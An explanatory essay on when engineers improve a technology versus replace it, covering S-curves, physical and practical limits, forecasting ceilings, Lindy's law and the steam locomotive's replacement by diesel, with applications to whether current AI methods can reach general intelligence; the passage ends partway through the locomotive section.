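# Engineering development and technology replacement, and what their history implies for AI

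## What does the claim say, and what counts as a different technology?

An engineer who wants more from a technology can develop it or replace it. Development means improving a technology while keeping its operating principle, the basic way in which it does its job. James Watt developed the steam engine when he added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's design. The engine then burned far less coal but worked in the same basic way. Replacement means using a technology with a different operating principle for the same job. The turbojet, which drives an aircraft forward by throwing hot gas backwards, replaced the piston engine and propeller on fast aircraft.

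According to a common view of technical history, engineers improve a technology until further gains are too small or too costly, and then a different technology has to take over. People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence. If present methods have a limit below general intelligence (roughly, the ability to do most intellectual work that people can do), improving them will not be enough, and somebody will have to invent a different method to reach it.

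The idea took its modern form in the 1980s. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant argued that engineers sometimes abandon a working technology because science gives them reason to expect trouble with it. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) borrowed the word "paradigm" from the history of science to argue that engineers mostly follow a path of normal improvement inside one paradigm and occasionally move to another. The management consultant Richard Foster popularised the S-curve, the picture most people now have in mind, in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986).

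An S-curve is a path of performance that rises slowly, then fast, then flattens towards a ceiling. Murray (2008) explains this shape in *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture to business students at MIT. Early on, engineers are still learning, and most of their experiments fail. Later they settle on an overall design and can work on narrow, well-defined problems, so each year of effort improves performance more. Eventually they reach limits set by the broad technical choices they made at the start. Improvements move a technology along its curve, and a switch to a different technology starts a new curve. Murray warned her students that the curve is a tool for provoking discussion and "not a magic forecasting tool".

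### The claim in steps

Spelled out, the claim is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology has a limit on some measure of performance.
2. Development brings the technology close to that limit.
3. People want more performance than the limit allows, and will pay for it.
4. A different technology exists, or someone can invent one, that goes further on the same measure.
5. So users switch to the different technology.

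If any premise fails, the conclusion no longer follows. Aircraft speed is a good example because the pattern held for decades and then stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay of May 2026, describes the air-speed record as the work of three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and gave way to a better one. The record then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to build anything better. The rocket-powered X-15 had flown at about twice that speed in 1967, so the limit was demand rather than technology. As early as 1979, in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, the mechanical engineer John Lienhard doubted that much motive remained for raising air speeds, since starting, stopping and turning now determined how quickly a person could get anywhere.

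A switch can also happen when the premises are false. Users may move to something cheaper or more convenient while the old technology still has plenty of room for improvement. So a replacement in the historical record does not show that the old technology had reached a limit.

Applied to AI, the argument also needs the premise that present methods have a limit below general intelligence. Most of the difficulty is in working out where the limit is. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, starts from the observation that nothing grows exponentially forever, and gives the example of bacteria that multiply until they reach the side of the dish. That is right, and it supports the existence of a limit, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Astral Codex Ten accepts that every exponential trend must flatten eventually, but objects to assuming that it will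 do so just when a forecaster happens to be looking at it, or just below the level of capability that worries people.

### Improved, replaced or complete

Lienhard wanted to compare how fast technologies had improved over six centuries, from medieval clocks to printed circuits. To draw a curve for each one, he had to decide where one technology ended and another began, so his paper contains unusually explicit definitions.

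He called development "improvement". He counted a technology as replaced, rather than merely improved, when a new development "redefines the character of the device", as when electrical timekeeping elements were introduced into the mechanical clock. He counted a technology as complete when further inventions could no longer improve it indefinitely. His example was the steam power plant, whose efficiency, he wrote, had for a century been limited mainly by the laws of thermodynamics and the strength of materials.

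Completion always refers to a particular measure. Engineers might try to raise a steam plant's total power, its power for a given weight, or its thermal efficiency (the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work). Lienhard called the plant complete only in efficiency. The claim about limits must also specify a measure, which is easy for speed or fuel consumption but harder for intelligence.

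Completion also doesn't automatically lead to replacement. Steam plants still generated most of the world's electricity when Lienhard declared them complete. Mechanical clocks, by contrast, were still gaining accuracy at roughly their old rate in the early twentieth century, by his figures, shortly before electrical clocks overtook them.

"Complete" is also too strong a word for his evidence. He dated the completion of steam power to about 1850, yet his own table lists one of the best engines of 1843 at 14 per cent efficiency and a plant of 1902 at nearly 27 per cent, a large enough gain to matter to an owner paying for coal. Improvement at the earlier exponential pace ended around 1850, but efficiency still rose a good deal after that.

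His test for replacement has a different weakness, because people can disagree about the "character" of a device. The economist Brian Arthur offers a sharper test in *The structure of invention* (2007). He defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. Every technology rests on what he calls a base principle, another name for the operating principle, which is the idea of putting some effect to use. A radically new technology achieves an existing purpose through a principle that is new to that purpose. In the 1930s, for example, people detected approaching aircraft by listening for them, and radar did the same job by picking up radio echoes. Watt's engine fails the test because a separate condenser is a new component, not a new principle. The test doesn't depend on the size of the gain, and Arthur remarks that improvements such as Watt's can matter more to the economy than pure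 inventions.

Even this test leaves room for argument, as Arthur admits. He describes the base principle of a clock as counting the beats of a stable frequency, which can come from a pendulum, a quartz crystal or ammonia molecules. By that definition, a quartz clock uses the same principle as a pendulum clock, and the change Lienhard called a total replacement was an improvement in one part. If we define the principle more narrowly, as a swinging weight that governs a train of gears, the change was a total replacement, as Lienhard said.

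### Physical and practical limits

A physical limit is a ceiling set by natural law. The standard example concerns heat engines, machines that turn heat into work. No engine that takes in heat at an absolute temperature *T*<sub>hot</sub> and gives off waste heat at *T*<sub>cold</sub> can convert a larger share of the heat into work than

1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub> / *T*<sub>hot</sub>

A steam engine with steam at 250°C (523 kelvin) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvin) can turn at most about 40 per cent of the heat it receives into work.

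A practical limit is the point at which further improvement is possible but no longer worth its cost. *The S-Curve*, a chapter in a handbook for managers, describes limits of this kind as constraints that either impede progress or make it "prohibitively expensive". A technology usually reaches its practical limit before the one set by natural law. In the steam example, an engineer could raise the ceiling from 40 to about 64 per cent by heating the steam to 600°C. Natural law allows this, but the boiler would need metal that stays strong at that temperature, and such metal is expensive. When Lienhard put "materials" next to thermodynamics in his account of steam, he combined a practical limit, which better metallurgy can raise, with a fixed physical one.

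It is easy to confuse a physical limit with a practical one. Murray uses disposable nappies as an exercise and marks a "physical limit" on the curve for the old kind, which had a core of absorbent padding. But the problem she describes is bulk. Manufacturers could make a nappy hold more only by adding padding, which made it much larger. It would then take up more shelf space and be less comfortable for the baby, and parents would not have wanted it. Super-absorbent polymers, patented in 1966 and introduced in 1974, allowed a thinner nappy to hold more.

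The claim about replacement only requires a technology to reach a practical limit, because buyers do not wait for it to reach its thermodynamic limit before switching to another. But practical limits depend on prices, materials and tastes, which change. A technology that seems to have no room left to improve at one price of fuel or steel may have years of improvement left at another, so an observer who sees progress slow down needs to know which kind of limit is responsible before concluding that a switch must follow.

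### The level of description

Whether an episode counts as development or replacement depends on how broadly one describes the technology. The turbojet is a replacement if the technology is the aircraft engine, because it does the piston engine's job on a different principle. If the technology is the whole aeroplane, the turbojet is a development, because it is a better engine for a machine that still flies by moving fixed wings through the air.

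Arthur and Lienhard classify this event differently. Arthur gives the turbojet as a leading example of a radically new technology. Lienhard draws a single curve for air transport, with powered balloons at the bottom and propeller aircraft, jets and rocket planes further up. In his account, flight replaces land travel. Neither is mistaken, because they classify technology at different levels.

There are several levels to choose from because, as Arthur explains, a technology consists of parts that each have their own purpose and so count as technologies too. These parts have parts of their own, sometimes five or six layers down. An engineer who replaces a part in a lower layer is also developing every technology that contains it. In an example from Murray's lecture, manufacturers of computer disk drives replaced ferrite read-write heads with thin-film ones, which improved the drives without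 changing their overall layout. Scholars disagree about what to call such changes. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, whose 1990 scheme Murray adapts, kept the word "radical" for innovations that change both the components and the way they fit together. Murray would call a large change in either one radical, and then specify which.

Anyone who picks the level at which a technology is named after seeing the outcome can make the claim about replacement come out true or false. If the name is broad enough, almost nothing is ever replaced. Lienhard's single entry for steam power plants, for example, runs from Newcomen's pistons to Charles Parsons's turbine, which is a very different machine. A narrow enough name has the opposite effect, because every new component then counts as a new technology. A fair test needs the job, the measure of performance and the level fixed in advance.

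### The claim applied to AI

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It then chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to write sentences, computer programs or instructions to other software.

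Most of these models use a network design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets the network weigh every earlier piece of the text when it processes each new piece. A transformer's parameters carry no knowledge at first, and training adjusts them in stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a person or an automatic check (such as running a program's tests) scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also improve models by scaling, which means using more parameters, data or computation.

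General intelligence has no agreed definition. In debates about AI it usually means the ability to do most intellectual work that people can do. Some writers require only the range of an ordinary adult, while others require the level of a leading expert in every profession, and some include physical work. The more a definition requires, the easier it is to argue that present methods will fall short of it.

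How broadly the claim defines "present methods" matters at least as much. The phrase may mean transformers trained with pretraining and reinforcement learning, neural networks of any design, or any computer programs that learn from data. Suppose that engineers replace the transformer with another kind of neural network, and the new system meets the chosen definition of general intelligence. A sceptic who had said that neural networks could not reach general intelligence would have been wrong, but one who had said this only of transformers might well have been right.

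## Why does one design get harder to improve, and can its limit be seen in advance?

The claim about replacement starts from the premises that a technology has a limit and that development brings it close to that limit. Engineers notice that each improvement takes more work than the one before. This is weaker evidence for these premises than it seems, because a design can get harder to improve while it is still far from its limit, or even if it has no limit.

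### Losses, easy gains and bottlenecks

Many machines do their work in stages, and each stage loses some of the energy it receives. In a steam locomotive, for instance, the boiler, the cylinders and the moving parts each waste a share of the fuel's energy. The overall efficiency is the product of the efficiencies of the stages:

η = η<sub>1</sub> × η<sub>2</sub> × … × η<sub>n</sub>

A machine's overall efficiency is the product of the efficiencies of its stages, and none of these can exceed 1, because no stage can deliver more energy than it takes in. If a machine has four stages, each 60 per cent efficient, it is 13 per cent efficient overall, and raising one stage to 90 per cent multiplies the total by 1.5. Once all four stages reach 90 per cent, the machine is 66 per cent efficient, and even perfecting one stage would multiply the total by only 1.11. The same argument applies to any measure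 that is a share of something, such as fuel efficiency or chemical yield. It doesn't apply to speed or to the number of transistors on a chip, which have no natural maximum of 1.

Engineers also start with the changes that give the most improvement for the least money, so the remaining changes are worse value. A householder, for example, seals the draughts before replacing the windows. But a new alloy or measuring instrument may allow cheap gains that nobody could have made ten years earlier, and improvement then gets easier for a while.

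As engineers improve one part of a design, another part eventually limits further progress. Suppose a product costs £100 to make, £80 for one step and £20 for another. If engineers cut the cost of the first step by three quarters, the total drops to £40. A second cut of three quarters lowers the total only to £25, of which £20 is the second step. Improving the first step alone can't bring the total below £20.

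### Parts that depend on one another

In most designs, a change to one part forces changes in others. A more powerful engine may need a stronger frame, which adds weight and uses up some of the extra power. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how much these dependencies between parts slow progress.

In the model, a technology consists of components, each with its own cost, and changing one component alters the costs of *d* components, itself included. To improve the design, the model repeatedly picks a component at random, draws new random costs for it and every component that depends on it, and keeps the new costs only if they add up to less than the old ones.

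In the simplest case, a design has a single component, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is *c*, an attempt succeeds with probability *c*, and a success halves the cost on average. Half of all attempts succeed when the cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred when it is 0.01. The average cost after *t* attempts is 1 / (1 + *t*), so it takes one attempt to reach a half, three to reach a quarter and seven to reach an eighth. Improvement slows even though the model doesn't take the easy gains first, because the lower the cost gets, the less likely a random attempt is to beat it.

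Links between parts make this much worse. Suppose every component has reached a cost of 0.1. A component with no links improves in 10 per cent of attempts. If two components have to change together, their new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens in 2 per cent of attempts. With three, the figure is 0.45 per cent. In the long run the cost follows a power law:

*c* ∝ *t*<sup> −1/(γ*d*)</sup>

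Here γ measures how hard a component is to improve by itself, and equals 1 in the examples above. To halve the cost, engineers must multiply the total number of attempts by 2<sup>γ*d*</sup>, which is 2 for independent parts and 8 when γ*d* = 3. In the second case, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20 per cent. McNerney and colleagues point out that real industries often show a similar cut for each doubling of total production.

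When some components have more links than others, the components that improve most slowly eventually account for most of the cost. Progress then stalls for long periods and resumes with a large step when an attempt to improve one of these components succeeds. An observer could easily mistake such a stall for the flat top of an S-curve.

Costs in the model can get as close to zero as one likes. Improvement keeps slowing but never stops, so a slowdown alone doesn't show that a technology has a limit.

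The model assumes that engineers try changes at random, which they don't. McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better. They also concede that real improvements often come from changing which parts depend on which, while their model keeps those links fixed. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that neither this model nor the earlier ones it grew out of include the exchange between science and technology. These omissions matter most for predicting how fast a particular technology will improve. They don't affect the basic reason for the slowdown, which is that a better design leaves fewer ways to improve it.

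### How much the effort rises

Foster's best-known example is phthalic anhydride, a chemical used in paints and soft plastics. Manufacturers made it from naphthalene. By Murray's account, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other firms spent about 100 man-years between 1940 and 1958 trying to make the process more efficient, and performance improved steadily. They spent another 70 man-years between 1958 and 1972 but achieved little, and eventually progress stopped.

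Orthoxylene, a different raw material, gave about 20 per cent more product per pound than naphthalene. But until the early 1960s it also cost about 20 per cent more, which cancelled the advantage. It became competitive with naphthalene when advances in oil refining made it more plentiful. So the switch was due only partly to the stalled research on naphthalene, and partly to progress in another industry.

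In computer chips, by contrast, progress continued while the effort grew. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings, so the number of researchers doubled roughly once a decade.

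A graph of chip density against time doesn't show this extra effort. The power law above explains how this can happen. If the number of attempts grows by a fixed percentage each year, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, even though each attempt achieves less than the last. Progress may therefore slow simply because an industry has stopped adding researchers.

Whether ideas have become "harder to find" depends on whether progress is measured in doublings, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, or in the amount of transistor density added. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* uses the second measure to object to an earlier draft of their paper, which reported a 25-fold increase in the researchers needed for each doubling. It points out that chip density had by then doubled about 25 times, to some 32 million times its starting level, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much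 density as the first. Needing 25 times as many researchers seems a small increase by comparison. Neither measure shows whether a practical limit is near, because that depends on what buyers will pay for the next step compared with what it costs.

The pattern of rising effort is common, but it has exceptions. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the work of Bloom and colleagues alongside other studies and finds the pattern across varied fields, though the title includes "mostly" as a caution. Murray's lecture gives a counterexample from Clayton Christensen's research on computer disk drives. The amount of data that manufacturers fitted into a given area of disk grew by an average of 34 per cent a year from 1970 to 1989, or about 260-fold. Each unit of engineering effort produced more improvement over those years than before, so an engineer waiting for diminishing returns as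 a sign to switch designs would have waited two decades.

### Why early data do not show the ceiling

Suppose that a technology does have a ceiling and does follow an S-curve. It might seem that an analyst could plot the data so far, fit a curve and read off where it will flatten. The usual curve for this purpose is the logistic:

P(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t<sub>0</sub>)))

P is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and t<sub>0</sub> is the time when performance reaches half the ceiling.

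Early on, when t is far below t<sub>0</sub>, the exponential term is much larger than 1 and the formula reduces to

P(t) ≈ L exp(−k t<sub>0</sub>) × exp(kt)

This is exponential growth. The ceiling L appears only in the product L exp(−k t<sub>0</sub>), where t<sub>0</sub> is the midpoint, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint can produce the same early data as a low ceiling with an early one.

Two curves illustrate the problem. Both start at 1, nearly double each year at first, and follow P = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2<sup>−t</sup>), where t is time in years and L is the ceiling, which is 100 for one curve and 1,000 for the other.

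| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |

After three years the curves are 6 per cent apart, and a measurement error of that size would hide the difference. After seven years one is twice as high as the other, but by then the first technology has already passed half its ceiling.

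In a logistic curve, performance P grows at a proportional rate of k(1 − P/L), where L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when P is far below it. At a tenth of the ceiling, this rate is only a tenth lower than at the start, and that small drop is the only evidence of the ceiling in the data. An analyst who doesn't already know k has to estimate it from the same few points. More precise measurements make the ceiling easier to estimate, as does waiting for growth to slow further.

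Better data won't remove another difficulty. Choosing the logistic formula means assuming a ceiling. The power law of McNerney and colleagues may fit the same record over a limited stretch, since it also slows down, but it predicts slow improvement without end.

### Calculating a limit

Sometimes nobody needs to fit a curve because the limit follows from known science. Phthalic anhydride is a good case. A molecule of naphthalene contains ten carbon atoms and a molecule of phthalic anhydride contains eight, so a perfect process turns each molecule of the first into one of the second and discards two carbon atoms. The product picks up oxygen along the way and ends up heavier than the raw material. With molecular weights of 128 and 148, a pound of naphthalene can yield at most

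148 / 128 = 1.16 pounds

of phthalic anhydride. Orthoxylene has eight carbon atoms, all of which can end up in the product, and a molecular weight of 106. Its maximum is 148 / 106 = 1.40 pounds. The yields in Murray's lecture, 1.2 and 1.4 pounds, are these maximums in round figures. A chemist could have worked them out in 1940, before the firms spent any of their 170 man-years.

The calculation gives the physical limit for only one raw material, but that limit cannot be inferred from the early part of a curve. It does not estimate how much research it will take to get close to the limit, or when that research will stop being worth the money.

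Astral Codex Ten gives epidemics as another example of a process that forecasters can understand well enough to predict. Suppose each patient would infect three others in a population with no immunity. Once two thirds of the population is immune, each patient infects only one other on average, and the number of new cases stops growing. Someone who knows how infectious the disease is can calculate that threshold while cases are still rising exponentially.

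The same essay argues that AI forecasters have only part of this knowledge. They know roughly what data centres cost and how fast companies can build them. They don't know why a model's performance improves so regularly with scaling, or how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data. Nobody has an equation for the maximum intelligence of a neural network like the one for a pound of naphthalene.

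### Forecasts that flattened a trend too soon

Forecasters who lack such a calculation may still feel that a trend has gone on long enough. Astral Codex Ten collects examples of people who predicted a levelling-off that didn't come. In one, from early 2026, researchers fitted a curve to AI capabilities. The two older examples concern birth rates and solar power. They test how well people can judge when a curve will bend, though neither measures a technology's performance.

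The United Nations regularly projects each country's fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024), a blog post, compares the projections published from 2010 onwards with what happened. Between 2010 and 2019, South Korea's rate fell from 1.22 to 0.91 and Finland's from 1.86 to 1.36, while the UN repeatedly projected a recovery in both countries. This was a worse error than expecting the decline to level off too early, because the UN got the direction of change wrong.

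However, the post's six main cases are countries with some of the steepest falls in fertility, where projections were likely to be too high. A commenter who had published on the subject replied that fertility had mostly fallen less than the UN expected in the countries where most future births will occur. The Economist's *The UN revises down its population forecasts* credits UN demographers with a good record on world population despite mistakes about individual countries. The UN's errors therefore show a habit of flattening trends too early for countries where fertility was already low, but not in general.

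The evidence on solar power is stronger. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared actual installations with the projections in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook*. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), he says that every edition since 2002 "assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract". In the 2018 edition's baseline, new installations fall to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 664 gigawatts in 2025.

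Part of the explanation is that the lines on Hoekstra's chart show a scenario in which governments keep roughly their current policies, rather than plain predictions, as the energy researcher Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. He still finds the scenario inconsistent, because the cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20 to 25 per cent with each doubling of total production. Two decades of constant installations would therefore make panels much cheaper, which should increase sales. He suggests that the IEA's model may have put an arbitrary cap on the share of solar and wind power. The agency later raised its forecast for renewable energy as a whole, and Gabbatiss (2022) traces how far in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*.

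Astral Codex Ten goes too far the other way in claiming that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports that growth in annual installations fell from 85 per cent in 2023 to 32 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025. Forecasters then went from underestimating installations to overestimating them. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) quotes the research firm BloombergNEF: "2026 is the year when the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic." In early 2025, the firm expected 753 gigawatts of installations in 2026. By the end of November 2026, it had cut that forecast to 556 gigawatts, 15 per cent below its own total for 2025.

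Global solar installations are forecast to fall in 2026, although the panels themselves have not reached a limit. China, which installed more than half the world's new capacity in 2025, has stopped guaranteeing solar producers a fixed price, and several large markets have more midday electricity than their grids can use. As panels became cheaper, the grid's ability to use their electricity became a constraint. The dip may be temporary, since Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) includes a forecast of recovery from 2027.

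In pv magazine's *BNEF flags potential global solar slowdown in 2026 as China cools* (2025), BloombergNEF analyst Jenny Chase argued that China could not keep up its pace, so the world market would probably flatten or shrink. She underestimated the size of the fall, but she got the direction right because she knew who was buying the panels and why.

### Lindy's law

Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a default for forecasters who have no such knowledge. Under this rule of thumb, something is likely to last about as long again as it already has. An exact form of the law follows from an assumption about how lifetimes vary.

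Suppose that lifetimes T follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. This means that the chance of lasting longer than x years is

P(T > x) = m / x

for any x above m, the shortest possible lifetime. Now take something that has already lasted a years. The chance that it lasts at least t more is the chance of reaching a + t divided by the chance of reaching a:

(m / (a + t)) ÷ (m / a) = a / (a + t)

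The unknown m cancels out. Setting t equal to a gives a probability of one half, so a trend that has lasted for time a has an even chance of lasting as long again. Astral Codex Ten counts about seven years of rapid AI scaling since 2019 and puts the chance that the trend ends within the next two years at 22 per cent (1 − 7/9).

The essay says that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it has already lasted, but that is true only of the median. The chance that a process of age a lasts at least a further time t is a / (a + t), and the mean remaining life is the area under this curve, which is infinite. The mean has no limit because a few processes last extremely long. One in a hundred lasts at least another 99 times its current age, and one in a thousand at least another 999 times. For a seven-year-old trend, the central 95 per cent of outcomes run from about nine more weeks to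 273 more years.

An exponent of 1 is also a choice, and someone who knows nothing about a process has no basis for choosing one exponent over another. With an exponent of 2, the chance of lasting t more years is the square of a / (a + t). The mean remaining life is then exactly a, so "on average" would be correct, but the median drops to 0.41a. The chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years rises from 22 to 40 per cent.

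The argument for an exponent of 1 is that the observer arrives at a random moment. Astral Codex Ten imagines a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and passes one with a sign showing that it last erupted ten minutes ago. If the visitor is equally likely to arrive at any point between two eruptions, the formula gives an 86 per cent chance of an eruption within the next hour. This reasoning fails when something about the trend prompted the question, because the moment is then not random. People tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has just become spectacular or has just started to falter.

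The rule also assumes that the risk of ending falls with age, so a process twice as old is half as likely to end in the coming month. That may be reasonable for a book that has stayed in print for a century, but it is wrong for a radioactive atom, whose risk of decay never changes, and for a 90-year-old, whose risk of death is rising.

The result of Lindy's law also depends on when the trend is taken to have begun. According to SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), the fall in installations expected for 2026 would be the first in more than 20 years. With a = 20, the law gives about a 5 per cent chance that growth would stop in the following year. The forecast in Power Technology counts an earlier fall in 2018, so the run of growth is only seven years old and the chance rises to 12.5 per cent. Both figures made the fall look unlikely,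 although Chase had good reasons to think it probable. One surprise doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but anyone who knew about China's change of policy had no reason to rely on the rule.

The same applies to a technology with a calculable ceiling. In 1958, after 18 years of steady gains from naphthalene, Lindy's law would have given an even chance of another 18 years of gains, but a chemist could have compared the current yield with the maximum of 1.16 pounds.

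## Why did railways give up the steam locomotive?

Railways in the United States replaced steam locomotives with diesels quickly. Diesels hauled 0.2 per cent of railway freight in 1941, just over half in 1951 and 98 per cent in 1959, according to figures that the engineer P. A. McGee contributed to the printed discussion of H. F. Brown's paper *Economic Results of Diesel Electric Motive Power on the Railways* (1961). The steam locomotive is often cited as a technology that was replaced because it could not be improved any further, but the speed of the change doesn't show this, because railways could have switched this fast even if steam could still have been improved.

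### How the locomotive worked and what held it back

In a conventional steam locomotive, coal burns on a grate at the back of the boiler. Hot gas from the fire passes through tubes surrounded by water, boils the water and leaves through the chimney. The steam pushes pistons back and forth, and rods from the pistons turn the driving wheels. The used steam escapes up the chimney in blasts that draw fresh air through the fire, so the fire burns harder when the engine works harder.

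A more powerful steam locomotive needs more steam, and so a bigger boiler and grate. But it still has to get round curves, fit under bridges and keep the weight on each axle within what the track can bear. A museum article, The Henry Ford's *The Allegheny Articulated Steam Locomotive* (2021), presents one of the largest American designs as a feat of fitting an efficient engine into the limited space.

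Once the grate is as large as it can be, the only way to get more power is to burn coal faster. This requires a stronger draught, which lifts small pieces of coal off the grate and throws them out of the chimney unburned. According to *Thermal Efficiency*, a web page on steam engineering, the efficiency of a coal-fired boiler falls in a straight line as the firing rate rises.

Steam locomotives also lose energy through their exhaust. Power stations and steamships have condensers, but a locomotive has little room for one, so it releases its steam into the air at 100°C or more. This would lower the maximum efficiency of the steam engine in the first section's example from 40 per cent to 29 per cent (1 − 373/523).

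The real limit is lower still, because the water absorbs most of its heat before it reaches the steam's final temperature. Engineers allow for this with the Rankine cycle, an idealised steam engine. *Improving Performance and Efficiency* quotes a book by the engineer David Wardale, which puts the Rankine limit for South Africa's 25NC class at 17 per cent. Tests with a dynamometer car, a carriage of instruments that measures a locomotive's pull, implied an efficiency of only 3.3 per cent at 90 km/h and full power, about a fifth of that limit.

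### Where the energy went

Wardale tried to modernise steam locomotives in South Africa and China after most countries had scrapped theirs. He also calculated where the energy went in the QJ, China's standard heavy freight locomotive. The figures below, which *Thermal Efficiency* takes from his book, follow the energy from the coal to the drawbar, the hook that pulls the train. Each is the share of the energy entering a stage that is left at the end of it, and the bottom row is the product of these shares.

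| Stage | Standard QJ | Proposed modification | Projected "third generation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning the coal | 78% | 87% | 95% |
| Getting the heat into the steam | 78.2% | 80% | 90% |
| Supplying pumps and other auxiliaries | 93.1% | 94% | 96% |
| Turning steam into work on the pistons | 16.4% | 19.05% | 22% |
| Carrying that work to the wheels | 89% | 93% | 94% |
| Moving the locomotive itself | 94% | 95% | 96% |
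| **Overall, at the drawbar** | **7.8%** | **11.0%** | **16.3%** |

Only the first column describes a locomotive that existed. The other two are Wardale's estimates of what engineers could build. *Thermal Efficiency* mentions no test for the first column, so even the 7.8 per cent may be partly calculated.

The proposed modification would have raised efficiency by 41 per cent. Better combustion would have multiplied efficiency by 1.12, better cylinders by 1.16, and the other four stages together by 1.09. The third generation would have been about twice as efficient as the standard engine.

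After that there would have been much less to gain. The cylinder stage can never get near 100 per cent efficiency, because its losses include the heat that any engine of this kind has to throw away. If every other stage of the third-generation locomotive were perfect, the whole machine would still be only 22 per cent efficient. Wardale thought that only adding a condenser could improve on this. The Argentine engineer Livio Dante Porta estimated that a condensing locomotive could reach 25 per cent.

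### What late development achieved

American builders concentrated on power. According to Brown, the output of the most powerful steam locomotives rose from 1,500 horsepower in 1915 to 5,000 in 1935, and later to nearly 7,800 for special duties. The Henry Ford credits the "superpower" designs of the Lima Locomotive Works with a 25 to 30 per cent gain in efficiency as well.

The French engineer André Chapelon, and later Porta and Wardale, tried to reduce the avoidable losses. For example, steam lost pressure in narrow, badly shaped passages on its way through the engine, and smoother passages left more of that pressure to push the pistons. Wardale wrote that much of this work simply corrected mistakes in the original designs, and that it could bring large improvements without changing the boiler pressure, grate area or cylinder dimensions.

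Cylinder liners and piston rings in a steam locomotive could wear some thirty times as fast as the same parts in a diesel, and Wardale likewise saw no law of nature that required it. He was an advocate of steam, so his projections need some discounting, but an engine with an efficiency of 3.3 per cent out of a possible 17 clearly has a lot of room for improvement.

### The diesel's advantage in fuel

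A diesel locomotive burns oil inside the cylinders of its engine, so it needs no boiler. The burning gas is much hotter than any steam a locomotive boiler can supply. The engine turns a generator, which powers electric motors on the axles.

Estimates of how much more efficient diesels were depend on which steam locomotive they are compared with. Koffman (1952), in *Efficiency of Diesel Locomotives*, gave 11 per cent for steam and an estimated 28 per cent for diesel. Agnew (1952), *The Diesel-Electric Locomotive and the Railway Employees*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, reproduced a 1941 table with 7 per cent for an ordinary modern steam engine, 10 per cent for one with high-pressure steam and 30 per cent for the diesel. Brown put average efficiency at 6 per cent for steam and 26 per cent for diesel in main-line work, and at 1.5 and 15 per cent in yards, where locomotives sort wagons and steam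 engines spend much of the day standing with the fire lit.

Wardale estimated an efficiency of 16.3 per cent for a steam locomotive that nobody had built, and Porta estimated 25 per cent for a condensing one. All the main-line figures for the diesel are higher than both. Steam could still have become much more efficient, but on these estimates it could not have caught up with the diesel.

Oil cost more than coal for the same amount of energy, which cancelled part of diesel's efficiency advantage. According to official statistics in Agnew's thesis, the fuel to move 1,000 tons of train one mile in freight service in March 1949 cost 35 cents with coal and 17 cents with diesel. Diesel therefore cut the fuel cost by about half, while the efficiencies alone would suggest a cut of three quarters.

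Not every country chose the most efficient locomotive. Koffman put the efficiency of electric locomotives at only about 20 per cent. Yet in the discussion of Brown's paper, the British railway engineer S. B. Warder listed more than a dozen countries, including France, Italy and Japan, that were more interested in electrification than in diesels. He estimated that steam trains cost roughly twice as much to run as electric ones.

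### Repairs, water, pull and crews

Steam locomotives spent about half their working lives being serviced or repaired, while diesels were available more than 90 per cent of the time, according to Churella's *Corporate Culture and Marketing in the American Railway Locomotive Industry* (1995). On one line of the New Haven railway, 15 diesels replaced 46 steam locomotives.

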